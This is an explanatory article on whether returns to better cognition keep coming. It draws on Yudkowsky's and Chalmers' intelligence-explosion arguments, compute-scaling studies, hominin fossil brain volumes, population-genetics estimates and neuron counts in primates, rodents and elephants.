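# Whether returns to improving cognition scale with brain size, algorithms or compute

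## What would it mean for returns to intelligence to keep coming?

A fairly small difference between human and chimpanzee brains goes together with an enormous difference in what the two species have done. Chimpanzees are among humans' closest living relatives, and the human brain is broadly similar to theirs and only a few times larger, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Researchers who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether a similar gap could open between machines and humans, with machines ahead. To answer that, they need to know what the extra cognition made possible, which change in the brain produced it, and whether more of the same change would bring further gains.

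In economics, the returns on an input are the extra output that comes from using more of it. Returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less than the one before, as when a farmer spreads a tenth sack of fertiliser on a field that has already had nine. Cognitive returns are the gains in problem-solving ability that come from more or better thinking machinery. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the question of cognitive returns its modern form. Yudkowsky was concerned with reinvestment, in which a mind that gets better at thinking can use that ability to improve itself again. Whether this process continues or peters out depends on how large the returns are.

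### From brains to ability, and from ability to results

Someone with a stock of computing power who wants more thinking done can run more minds, run the same minds faster, build larger minds, or design better ones. Yudkowsky ranked these options informally, with the number of minds at the bottom, size and speed in the middle, and quality of design at the top. He argued that speed beats numbers because a fast processor can imitate several slow ones working in parallel, but several slow ones cannot always replace a fast one, since some steps have to wait for earlier steps to finish. He ranked design highest because, he argued, no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human engineer. He admitted that he had little evidence about size, since nobody has observed what happens when a human mind gains neurons and nothing else changes.

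The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, based his picture of the future on the input that Yudkowsky ranked lowest. In Hanson's model, growth comes from making many copies of human-level minds. He preferred this model because human minds are well understood, while larger or better-designed ones are guesswork. He added that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible.

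Whichever input someone chooses, the returns depend on two steps. More brain tissue or more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) has to produce more ability, and that ability has to produce results in the world. Gains can be lost at either step. Yudkowsky's example is John von Neumann, the mathematician whom many of his colleagues thought the cleverest person they had met. Von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person of his time, with a brain less than twice the average size. But he had only one child, so his ability brought very little return in offspring, which is what natural selection favors.

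This makes it easy for people to misunderstand each other. Someone who says returns to intelligence are diminishing may mean that bigger brains are not much cleverer. Or they may mean that cleverer people do not get much more done, perhaps because the easy discoveries are gone or because being cleverer does not make experiments run faster. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

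### Good's argument and the missing number

The idea that machine intelligence might improve itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do better again, and Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" because he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess at the principles they would use.

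The argument gives a reason to expect improvement to repeat, but not to expect the second improvement to be as large as the first. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its maker can build a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on, a hundred generations multiply the starting level by almost 14,000. But Chalmers also considered a sequence in which a 10% gain produces only a 5% gain in the next generation, which produces 2.5% in the one after. Those gains compound to about 21%, however many generations follow.

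The thesis could also fail if there is a ceiling on intelligence, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. But Chalmers pointed out that for Good's conclusion to matter, the thesis only has to hold for some class of systems that humans can build, and over enough steps to get far beyond the human level.

A parody shows how much Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and passed on an objection from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is defined as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train still better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people would accept this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils'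 brains have limits. Good's argument has the same logic, so if its conclusion is more believable, that must be because machine design has better returns than teaching, which is an empirical question. Chalmers called the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

Chalmers also distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea often discussed alongside it. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and take over the work of designing computers. After the first two-year doubling, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This could happen without any machine becoming more intelligent in his sense. To show how much speed alone could matter, he asked readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second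 what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics to sort the possible outcomes. In a pile of uranium, the multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if k is below one. In the first self-sustaining pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The count grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and k would not have exceeded one without them. If every neutron had come out promptly and k had been the same, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of a chain reaction therefore depends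 on the time between rounds of splitting as well as on k.

For minds, k is the further improvement a mind gets from reinvesting one unit of improvement. Let the first gain be 1. If k is 0.9, the later gains are 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the total never passes 10. If k is 1.1, each gain produces a larger one, and the gain fifty rounds after the first is about 117 times as large. Recent models of AI research use a related measure, r, for software progress. Yudkowsky added that uranium is not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. He used the pile to set out three outcomes and the best argument he could give for each.

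He called the outcome with k below one a fizzle. The argument for it is that most interesting computing tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, because the number of possibilities to search is exponentially large. An amount of work w then returns only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. Reinvesting that return makes 1,006.908 units, which return 6.915. Adding 6.915 units to the original 1,000, instead of 6.908, raises the return by about seven millionths. To double the original return, the mind would need a million units of work.

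The collapse is not always so complete, because the formula adds an amount of work to a logarithm of work, so the result depends on the unit. If the same work is counted in bundles of 500, w is 2, and the series runs 0.693, 0.991, 1.096 but still levels off near 1.146, 65% above its start. In the accompanying scenario, engineers can build machines as able as von Neumann, but millions of them get only logarithmically more done than one. The easy discoveries have already been made in this scenario, faster chips don't justify the cost of a new factory, and life goes on much as before.

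In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that steady improvement across these fields took exponentially growing compute. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players, and with three-day weather forecasts that were more accurate by a third of a degree.

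The chess records also show that diminishing returns on an input do not slow progress as long as the input keeps growing exponentially. From 1957 to 2019, chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year and gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. On the fitted relationship, the extra compute would account for about 34 of those points. A fizzle therefore also requires the supply of compute to stop growing, which is why, in Yudkowsky's scenario, nobody builds the chip factories.

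If k is slightly above one, the result is combustion. The argument for this scenario rests on the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Its intelligent agents make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and growth has neither collapsed nor exploded. On this view, there is no clear reason why replacing carbon with silicon should change that, and any single AI would be a very small part of an economy of billions of people. AI would take over cognitive work bit by bit, and growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy's doubling time was between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.

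Yudkowsky expected an explosion, with k well above one and a short wait between rounds, for two reasons. First, evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance in the human line. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he conceded that this comparison is heavily oversimplified. Second, humans have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could make all of these improvements by rewriting its own software or getting more servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

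The second reason seems sound, but it shows only that growth would rise, not by how much. That depends on the yield from investing in better minds, which is in dispute. The yield might also change, so that k stays above one for a while and then drops below it.

The speed of growth also depends on the wait between rounds of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, proves that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless that wait shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each round. Training a new model or building a new kind of chip probably has some minimum duration, so such growth looks unlikely. Progress could still be very fast, since a decade of progress would arrive every year if AI made research ten times as fast.

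### Diminishing on which scale?

All of this assumes that someone can measure intelligence and see whether the gains are shrinking. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of the idea of runaway machine intelligence, says that any such hypothesis must first specify which quantity is supposed to grow. Intelligence is hard to treat as a quantity. Yudkowsky usually defined it as efficient optimization across many domains, meaning the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many fields without wasting effort, but he doubted that the historical record contains any matching quantity that a researcher could graph.

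Even if researchers agreed on a definition of intelligence, they would still have to choose a numerical scale for it. They might agree on which of two systems is more intelligent but have no way to tell whether it is twice as intelligent or a tenth more. Chalmers saw that this affects his own argument, because for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. He therefore allowed only measures that fit the ordinary idea of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what people take it to mean.

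Chess shows how much the choice of scale matters. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the same history of chess programs is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in strength. In the figures from Thompson and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about four. It is equally correct to describe these returns as logarithmic in Elo points or as less than proportionate, but far from logarithmic, in odds.

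*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in language models. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is then ln(s)/ln(p). At a success rate of 50%, a model that is 90% accurate on single steps can complete between six and seven steps, one that is 99% accurate can complete about 69, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693. The second improvement in accuracy is a tenth the size of the first, so progress appears to slow when measured by single-step accuracy, but each improvement makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

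The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best in the main test gave correct totals less than half the time. This was partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect. Larger models also stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, although the two hardly differed on the first step.

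The right scale depends on what people want the ability for. Sinha and colleagues argue for task length because employers often pay for time. That is reasonable for long projects where every step has to be right, but less so for a weather forecast, where a farmer cares about the error in degrees. Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. A quantity that goes to infinity by a certain date does so whether one plots the quantity or its logarithm. Other changes of scale can change the conclusion. As accuracy approaches 100%, the length of task a model can complete goes to infinity, even though the model has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

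Returns also differ from task to task, whatever scale is used. More intelligence doesn't help at noughts and crosses once a player has learned never to lose. In oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues found that the benefit of extra computing varied considerably between companies, perhaps because they drill in different rock. Yudkowsky collected a dozen or so growth records, from chess to published science, and concluded that no single law covers them. Chalmers argued that in an intelligence explosion, the ability that improves itself, which might be programming skill, need not be the ability people care about. The ability they care about would grow only as far as it is linked to the self-improving one. He found this link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

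Humans may have pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly by becoming able to pass on knowledge and add to it, a threshold that a species can cross only once. If so, the gap between the two species is poor evidence that a mind better than ours would gain as much again.

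## What does the growth of the human brain over evolution show?

Fossil skulls show how large a brain was, so they offer some evidence on whether humans pulled ahead because their brains improved. Researchers measure the space inside a skull and treat it as the brain's volume. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles these volumes for hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees today average 405 ml.

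| Species | When it lived | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | about 2.0–1.5 million years ago | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | about 1.6–1.5 million years ago | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | about 1.3–0.1 million years ago | 959 | 15 |
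| *Homo heidelbergensis* | about 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 512 | 2 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | before 175,000 to about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 100,000 years ago | 426 | 1 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | roughly 50,000–12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 | over 500 |

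The largest average brain sizes in the table are about four times the earliest ones, but the species do not form a single sequence, because several of them lived at the same time. Tattersall and colleagues count at least three lineages of *Homo* whose brains grew independently, while *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* kept small brains until quite recently. Brain growth also did not closely follow invention. The australopiths (*Australopithecus* and its near relatives) were making stone tools before 2.6 million years ago, which today's great apes do not match, but their brains stayed about the same size afterwards.

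Researchers disagree about whether the human brain grew steadily or in bursts. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) merged 14 earlier datasets into a series of 233 skulls from the past 3.2 million years and averaged their brain sizes in blocks of 100,000 years. Brain size hardly changed until about 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, stalled until 0.7 million and then grew again until near the end of the Ice Age. Over the whole period it rose by about 50% per million years. The pauses depend partly on block length, since longer blocks make the same data look more like steady growth.

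In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls covering about seven million years, allowing for body weight and how closely the species were related. They found that brains grew gradually within species, faster in later species than in earlier ones, and fastest in Neanderthals. Tattersall and colleagues think most of the increases came with the arrival of new species. The gradual account seems better supported, because Püschel and colleagues' result held when they repeated their analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates and classifications. On either account the growth was uneven, and Püschel and colleagues reject the idea that a single constant pressure drove it.

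### Cheaper thinking and larger brains

Yudkowsky thought this growth revealed something about the returns to improving cognition. His first argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. An animal can use its energy in any organ, and each use affects how many surviving offspring it has. If the last unit of energy used by the immune system added more offspring than the last unit used by the brain, animals that moved energy from the brain to the immune system would outbreed the rest. This would continue until the last unit added roughly the same number of offspring in every organ, which economists call equal marginal returns.

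If a mutation improves the brain's algorithms so that the same thinking takes 19% of the body's energy, the animal could use the saved energy for more thinking or for something else. If the animal is already clever enough to outwit deer, more thinking may not bring it more deer, and selection should then favor a smaller brain that does the same work. Selection should also favor a smaller brain if extra neurons add little to thinking because some part of the brain scales badly.

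Yudkowsky illustrated that second case with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 of them for hot dogs. If buns took no work, the cook would save nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so 54 units would still make only nine meals.

Yudkowsky concluded from the growth of hominin brains that neither kind of return was diminishing sharply. He compared this with the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting because light becomes cheap enough to use where it was not worth the money before.

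In a simple model, an animal with x units of brain tissue and algorithms of efficiency e gets ex units of thinking. Selection favors the x that maximizes B(ex) − cx, where B is the benefit in offspring and c is the number of offspring lost per unit of tissue. If B is a square root, doubling the efficiency doubles the best brain size. If B is a logarithm, the best size does not change, because log(ex) = log(e) + log(x) and efficiency only adds a constant. If the animal has no use for more than a fixed amount of thinking, doubling the efficiency halves the best size. So if better algorithms made brains grow, the fitness returns to thinking diminished more slowly than logarithmically, at least over the range that hominins covered. This would count against the logarithmic returns of the fizzle scenario.

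Even if returns to brain size are logarithmic, brains can evolve to be larger without any change in their algorithms when food becomes easier to get or the environment rewards thinking more. Diet is a plausible explanation for the growth of the human brain. *Shrunken Social Brains?*, a modeling paper on social interaction, notes that diet seems to be the main predictor of brain size among primates and that cooking may have fueled the human expansion. Fossils can't separate these causes because skulls don't show what algorithms a brain used or how hard food was to get.

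Even if better algorithms did cause the growth, the argument does not show how much a larger brain improves cognition when the algorithms stay the same. Someone would need to know that before building a larger copy of an existing mind. Yudkowsky admitted this, and suspected that most of the difference between australopiths and humans was algorithmic. He reasoned that organs can change size quickly when selection favors it, so a fourfold enlargement alone would not have taken so long.

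Gingerich's figures support him on this point. He estimated that hominin brain size typically shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, close to the usual figure for traits measured in living populations. The shifts mostly cancelled out, so the long-run rate was more than a thousand times lower. If they had all gone in the same direction, 3.2 million years of growth would have taken fewer than 100 generations. No population could sustain that rate, but even a hundredth of it would have been more than enough. Since australopith brains barely grew for over a million years, a larger brain with the same algorithms and the same diet probably did not bring enough benefit to justify the extra energy it used.

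Yudkowsky concluded that human evolution counts against the idea that every substantial gain in intelligence needs an exponential increase in hardware. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* took about four times as much brain, plus better algorithms, not a hundred times as much brain. But this evidence gives only a loose bound, because a fourfold increase is also two doublings, and nobody knows how many equal steps in ability separate the two species.

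### Brains as a by-product of fertility

Selection may not have favored large brains at all, according to a model with a more detailed energy budget. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulates females who divide their energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain each year as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. The brain learns and stores skills, which the female uses to get food. Her fertility depends only on the quantity of nearly mature egg follicles in her ovaries.

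In González-Forero's model, nothing selects directly for brain size, yet the adult brain grew from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, roughly the size in modern women. It grew because the genetic changes that enlarged the brain also raised the number of ovarian follicles later in life. When González-Forero set that correlation to zero, brain size did not evolve.

Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how to count the brain's contribution to fertility. In the model, a larger brain holds more skill, skill brings in energy, and the body uses that energy to grow follicles, so brain tissue still indirectly produces enough offspring to make up for the energy it uses. A run also ends when no small change in how the body divides its energy would raise fertility further, which is close to Yudkowsky's equal marginal returns. But the result depends on where the run starts. Under conditions that otherwise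 produce a human-sized brain, brain size could collapse if the ancestors had small bodies.

The model also supports Yudkowsky's conclusion about returns. Brains grew to human size only if the returns on learning diminished weakly, so that an already skilled individual still gained from learning more. These are returns on skill rather than on brain tissue, and González-Forero suggests that accumulated culture may have kept them from diminishing strongly.

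*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compared the model's results with the fossil record. The model ends at the right adult sizes for six species of *Homo*, but the path it takes is often implausible. It reaches Neanderthal size far too early, and the brain of *H. habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles. The correct final sizes are also weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because González-Forero chose several of its settings to produce them. The model therefore shows only that weakly diminishing returns could have produced a human brain.

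### How far can returns fall before evolution stops?

Yudkowsky's second argument concerns the total amount of selection, whatever its effect on brain size. He had noted that later advances in the human line did not take exponentially longer than earlier ones. An obvious reply is that time is a poor measure of how much selection occurred. Once hominins relied on intelligence to survive, more of the competition among them would have depended on brains, much as competition among scorpions might depend on armor. If selection on brains became a thousand times stronger, the last two million years could contain as much of it as all the time before, and returns could have fallen sharply without later advances taking exponentially longer.

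His answer uses two standard results from population genetics. A new mutation has advantage s if its bearers leave 1 + s offspring for every one left by an average member of the population. Its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, because most new mutations disappear by bad luck while they are still rare. If it does spread, doing so takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N.

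A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.12, so the spread takes 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years. About 320 such spreads could have occurred one after another in seven million years. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but one that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common.

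If returns fall, an improvement is less likely to spread and takes longer to do so. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance drops to 0.6% and the spread takes about 220,000 years. With 0.03%, the chance is 0.06% and the spread takes over two million years. So if each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped. Yudkowsky concluded that the record is hard to reconcile with strongly diminishing returns. If selection on brains did intensify, he thought it more likely meant that humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees, because so much more selection went into human brains.

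This conclusion does not seem to follow, because the advantage s is the product of how much a mutation improves thinking and how many extra offspring that improvement brings. If the first falls while the second rises, s can stay the same, and the formulas would give the same result. For example, if the cleverest of ten rivals wins the mate, being 1% cleverer than the others may bring many more offspring, even if it helps very little in finding food. Yudkowsky accepted this for runaway sexual selection, where everyone prefers the mate who seems smartest, and said that such gains would not carry over to an AI working on a scientific problem. But the same applies to anything that increased the reproductive benefit of cleverness, and he thought it very likely that this benefit rose.

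It is unclear whether rivalry drove brain growth. An earlier version of González-Forero's model included competition between individuals and between groups. It produced arms races in brain size, but large brains use so much energy that the races did not lead to stable human-sized brains and bodies. However, the model cannot test sexual selection because it contains only females, which reproduce without mates. Tattersall and colleagues think brain growth was too irregular for social competition to explain, while Püschel and colleagues say its acceleration is consistent with feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language.

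The argument has another gap, because the formulas describe what happens to a useful mutation after it appears, but not how many useful mutations are still available. Returns could also diminish because good mutations become rarer, even if each one is as valuable as before. The best evidence against this is that brain growth sped up in later species, but that is evidence about size, and stronger selection could have made up for useful mutations becoming rarer.

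Another reason Yudkowsky doubted that returns were falling is that one species is far ahead of the rest. If returns were falling, he argued, the leading species should have slowed down and others should have nearly caught up, just as millions of species are poisonous and none dominates by having much better poison. But humans pulled far ahead only recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as those of *H. sapiens* until they died out about 40,000 years ago, and *H. erectus* in Asia was still gaining brain volume about 110,000 years ago. Chimpanzees never caught up, but some closer relatives kept pace, at least in brain size, for most of the time that human brains were growing.

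### Why brains stopped growing

Human brains have not become larger for a long time. A *H. sapiens* skull from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, had a brain volume of about 1,450 ml, which is more than today's average. One explanation is that the cognitive returns to larger brains fell. Another is that something unrelated to cognition limited brain size, in which case the end of growth is little evidence about cognitive returns.

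Childbirth is the usual candidate for such a limit, because a baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky thought this was enough to explain why nobody is born with a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would bring superintelligence. But he doubted that humans are at the limit, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth. Neanderthal brains are further evidence that the limit leaves room for larger heads. The largest in the data from Tattersall and colleagues measured 1,740 ml.

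Energy is another possible limit. According to *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, recent work suggests that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Doubling the neurons would then double the energy needed, and brains could stop evolving to be larger because they required too much food, even if each added neuron was still as useful as the last.

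Yudkowsky inferred that selection for larger brains has been weak in recent evolution. He could not tell whether this was because larger brains no longer added much ability or because extra ability no longer led to having many more children.

Human brains may have shrunk since the late Ice Age, by about 11% on average in the figures from Tattersall and colleagues. They attribute this to language and symbolic thought, which they think gave better results with less brain tissue, making the surplus a waste of energy. If they are right, better algorithms were followed by a smaller brain, the reverse of the Jevons paradox. Yudkowsky's argument predicts this result when returns diminish sharply.

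Researchers disagree about whether the human brain has shrunk. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the shrinkage to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people needed smaller brains once their societies could store knowledge for them. Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size* reports that Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalyzed the same data and found no such drop. Part of their objection, according to the broadcaster TRT World, was that 578 of the 987 specimens came from the last 100 years and only 23 from the period in question, and that those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali.

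DeSilva told the magazine Discover that fifty years of research had consistently found smaller brains in modern humans, and that his team had asked only when the change happened. Villmoare doubts that brains shrank at any point in the history of the species. He argued in Advanced Science News' *No, the human brain did not shrink* that selection would not reduce an organ that people need for solving complex problems. That argument is weak, because selection could well shrink an organ that uses a lot of energy if a smaller one solved the same problems. His criticism of the data is stronger, but it weakens the case for the date of 3,000 years ago more than the longer comparison with the Ice Age. That comparison is also limited because it relies on only 29 old skulls.

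### Only successful planets have observers

All of this evidence comes from Earth, the only planet where intelligent life is known to have evolved. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how hard it is to evolve would live on a planet where it had. Its evolution here is therefore weak evidence that it evolves easily.

The timing of the steps is more informative. Yudkowsky explained this with an example based on work by Hanson. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes ten hours or a hundred hours on average. Almost all the lockpickers fail. The chance of opening a lock this hard is about the same in any given hour, and it is smaller for a harder lock. So a lock's difficulty affects how many people open it, but has little effect on how long the successful ones take. Those who open all five spend, on average, about as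 long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones.

If the evolution of intelligence included several very unlikely steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. With five such steps in four billion years, the typical gap would be several hundred million years, and the chance that a given step took four million years or less would be about 0.5%. Yudkowsky concluded that the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too quick to be such a step. For the roughly fifty million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans, the same calculation gives about 6%, which fits his view that such a step in that period is improbable but not impossible.

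Brains grew independently in several hominin lineages, which supports the same conclusion. Observers need only one lineage to become intelligent, so the selection effect does not explain why Neanderthals and the *H. erectus* of Java also evolved larger brains. However, these species shared a fairly recent ancestor, so a lucky step before they separated would have helped them all.

If there was a very unlikely step, it probably came much earlier, perhaps with the origin of life or of complex cells. Yudkowsky added that a step can be hard for evolution without being hard for engineers. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a few times, because a partly formed wheel is rarely useful to an animal. An engineer can design the whole wheel before building any of it.

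## Do bigger brains think better, across species and among people?

Living animals, unlike fossil hominins, can take tests, so researchers can compare the size of their brains directly with how well they perform.

### Which measure of the brain predicts performance?

Large animals tend to have large brains, and some of the extra tissue may only serve the larger body. For decades researchers allowed for this with the encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans have the highest EQ of any mammal, between 7 and 8. But the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel pointed out in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that EQ ranks some other species badly. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have much higher EQs than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests.

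The psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled laboratory studies of primates and found that some genera consistently outperformed others across many kinds of task. In 2007, according to Grand Valley State University, they tested how well eight measures of brain size, including EQ, predicted this general ability. The best predictors were the absolute sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, the layered outer part that handles much of perception and reasoning. In 2014, MacLean et al. gave two self-control problems to 36 species, most of them primates, and also found that absolute brain volume predicted performance better than relative volume did.

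Body size probably still matters a little. Deaner said in *Bigger is smarter* (2007) that researchers need some correction for it, since otherwise elephants and whales should be smarter than people. *A farewell to EQ* proposes a mild correction, based on the assumption that males and females of the same species are equally clever and that the larger sex's extra brain is due to its larger body. Under these assumptions, an animal with twice the body mass needs about 20% more brain to be as clever. This correction fits the results of primate tests better than EQ does.

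Laboratory tests might favor animals that cope well with captivity. To avoid this problem, Reader, Hager and Laland searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of five behaviors in wild primates, including tool use, deception and innovation (reviewed in *The ten-million-year explosion*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023). Across 62 species, one common factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the five behaviors. This factor correlated with brain volume. It also correlated with Deaner's laboratory scores, though only at 0.48.

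These correlations show that larger-brained primates tend to do better, but not whether each extra gram of brain adds as much as the last. In 1999, Beran, Gibson and Rumbaugh fitted a formula relating brain size to scores on a test in which an animal learns which object earns a reward and then has to adjust when the rewards change. The formula is a straight line, with every extra 100 ml of brain adding five points and no sign of diminishing returns. But it rests on only 12 groups of primates, and body size predicted the scores slightly better than brain size did. Applying it to humans also means extending the line to brains about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

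Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues estimated the general ability of 68 extinct primates and found that the largest rise came after the human line split from the gorilla line. However, they calculated those abilities from brain volume, so the result is not independent evidence of how much cleverer the primates with larger brains were.

### Why brains of equal size can hold different numbers of neurons

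Brain size is a much poorer guide to cognitive ability outside the primates. The capuchin monkey's behavior is far more flexible than that of the capybara, a giant South American rodent, but its brain weighs 52 grams and the capybara's weighs 75. A cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's.

Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that some groups of animals have far more neurons per gram of brain. To count neurons, her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that come from neurons, and counts small samples under a microscope. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons also get bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large.

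The human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and has about 86 billion neurons. If the scaling seen in rodents held at larger sizes, a rodent brain of that weight would have about 12 billion neurons, and one with 86 billion would weigh roughly 30 kg.

As brains get larger, each extra gram of tissue adds far fewer neurons in rodents, but almost as many in primates. In both groups, the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, by around 6 kilocalories a day per billion.

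Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up, and that its abilities may come simply from its very large number of neurons. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky's suspicion that most of the improvement since *Australopithecus* was algorithmic, though two brains with the same number of neurons could run very different algorithms.

Larger primate brains also differ from smaller ones in their wiring, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. If the pattern of connections stayed the same, a cortex with ten times as many neurons would have to be more than 20 times as large, because its fibers would have to reach further. Primates avoid this because a smaller share of the neurons in larger brains sends fibers over long distances. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a primate cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many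 with long-distance fibers.

### Elephants, whales and crows

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. This disproved Herculano-Houzel's earlier prediction that humans have more neurons than any other animal. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The cerebral cortex, which includes the neocortex, had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number.

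The researchers who counted the elephant's neurons took the result as support for the idea that neurons in the cortex are what matter for cognition. Before the count, they had proposed adding the neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, and on that measure the elephant would rank far above humans. The change is reasonable, because the extra neurons in the elephant's cerebellum may well control the trunk or process low-frequency calls. But because the researchers narrowed their hypothesis after seeing the elephant's brain, the elephant is weaker evidence for it.

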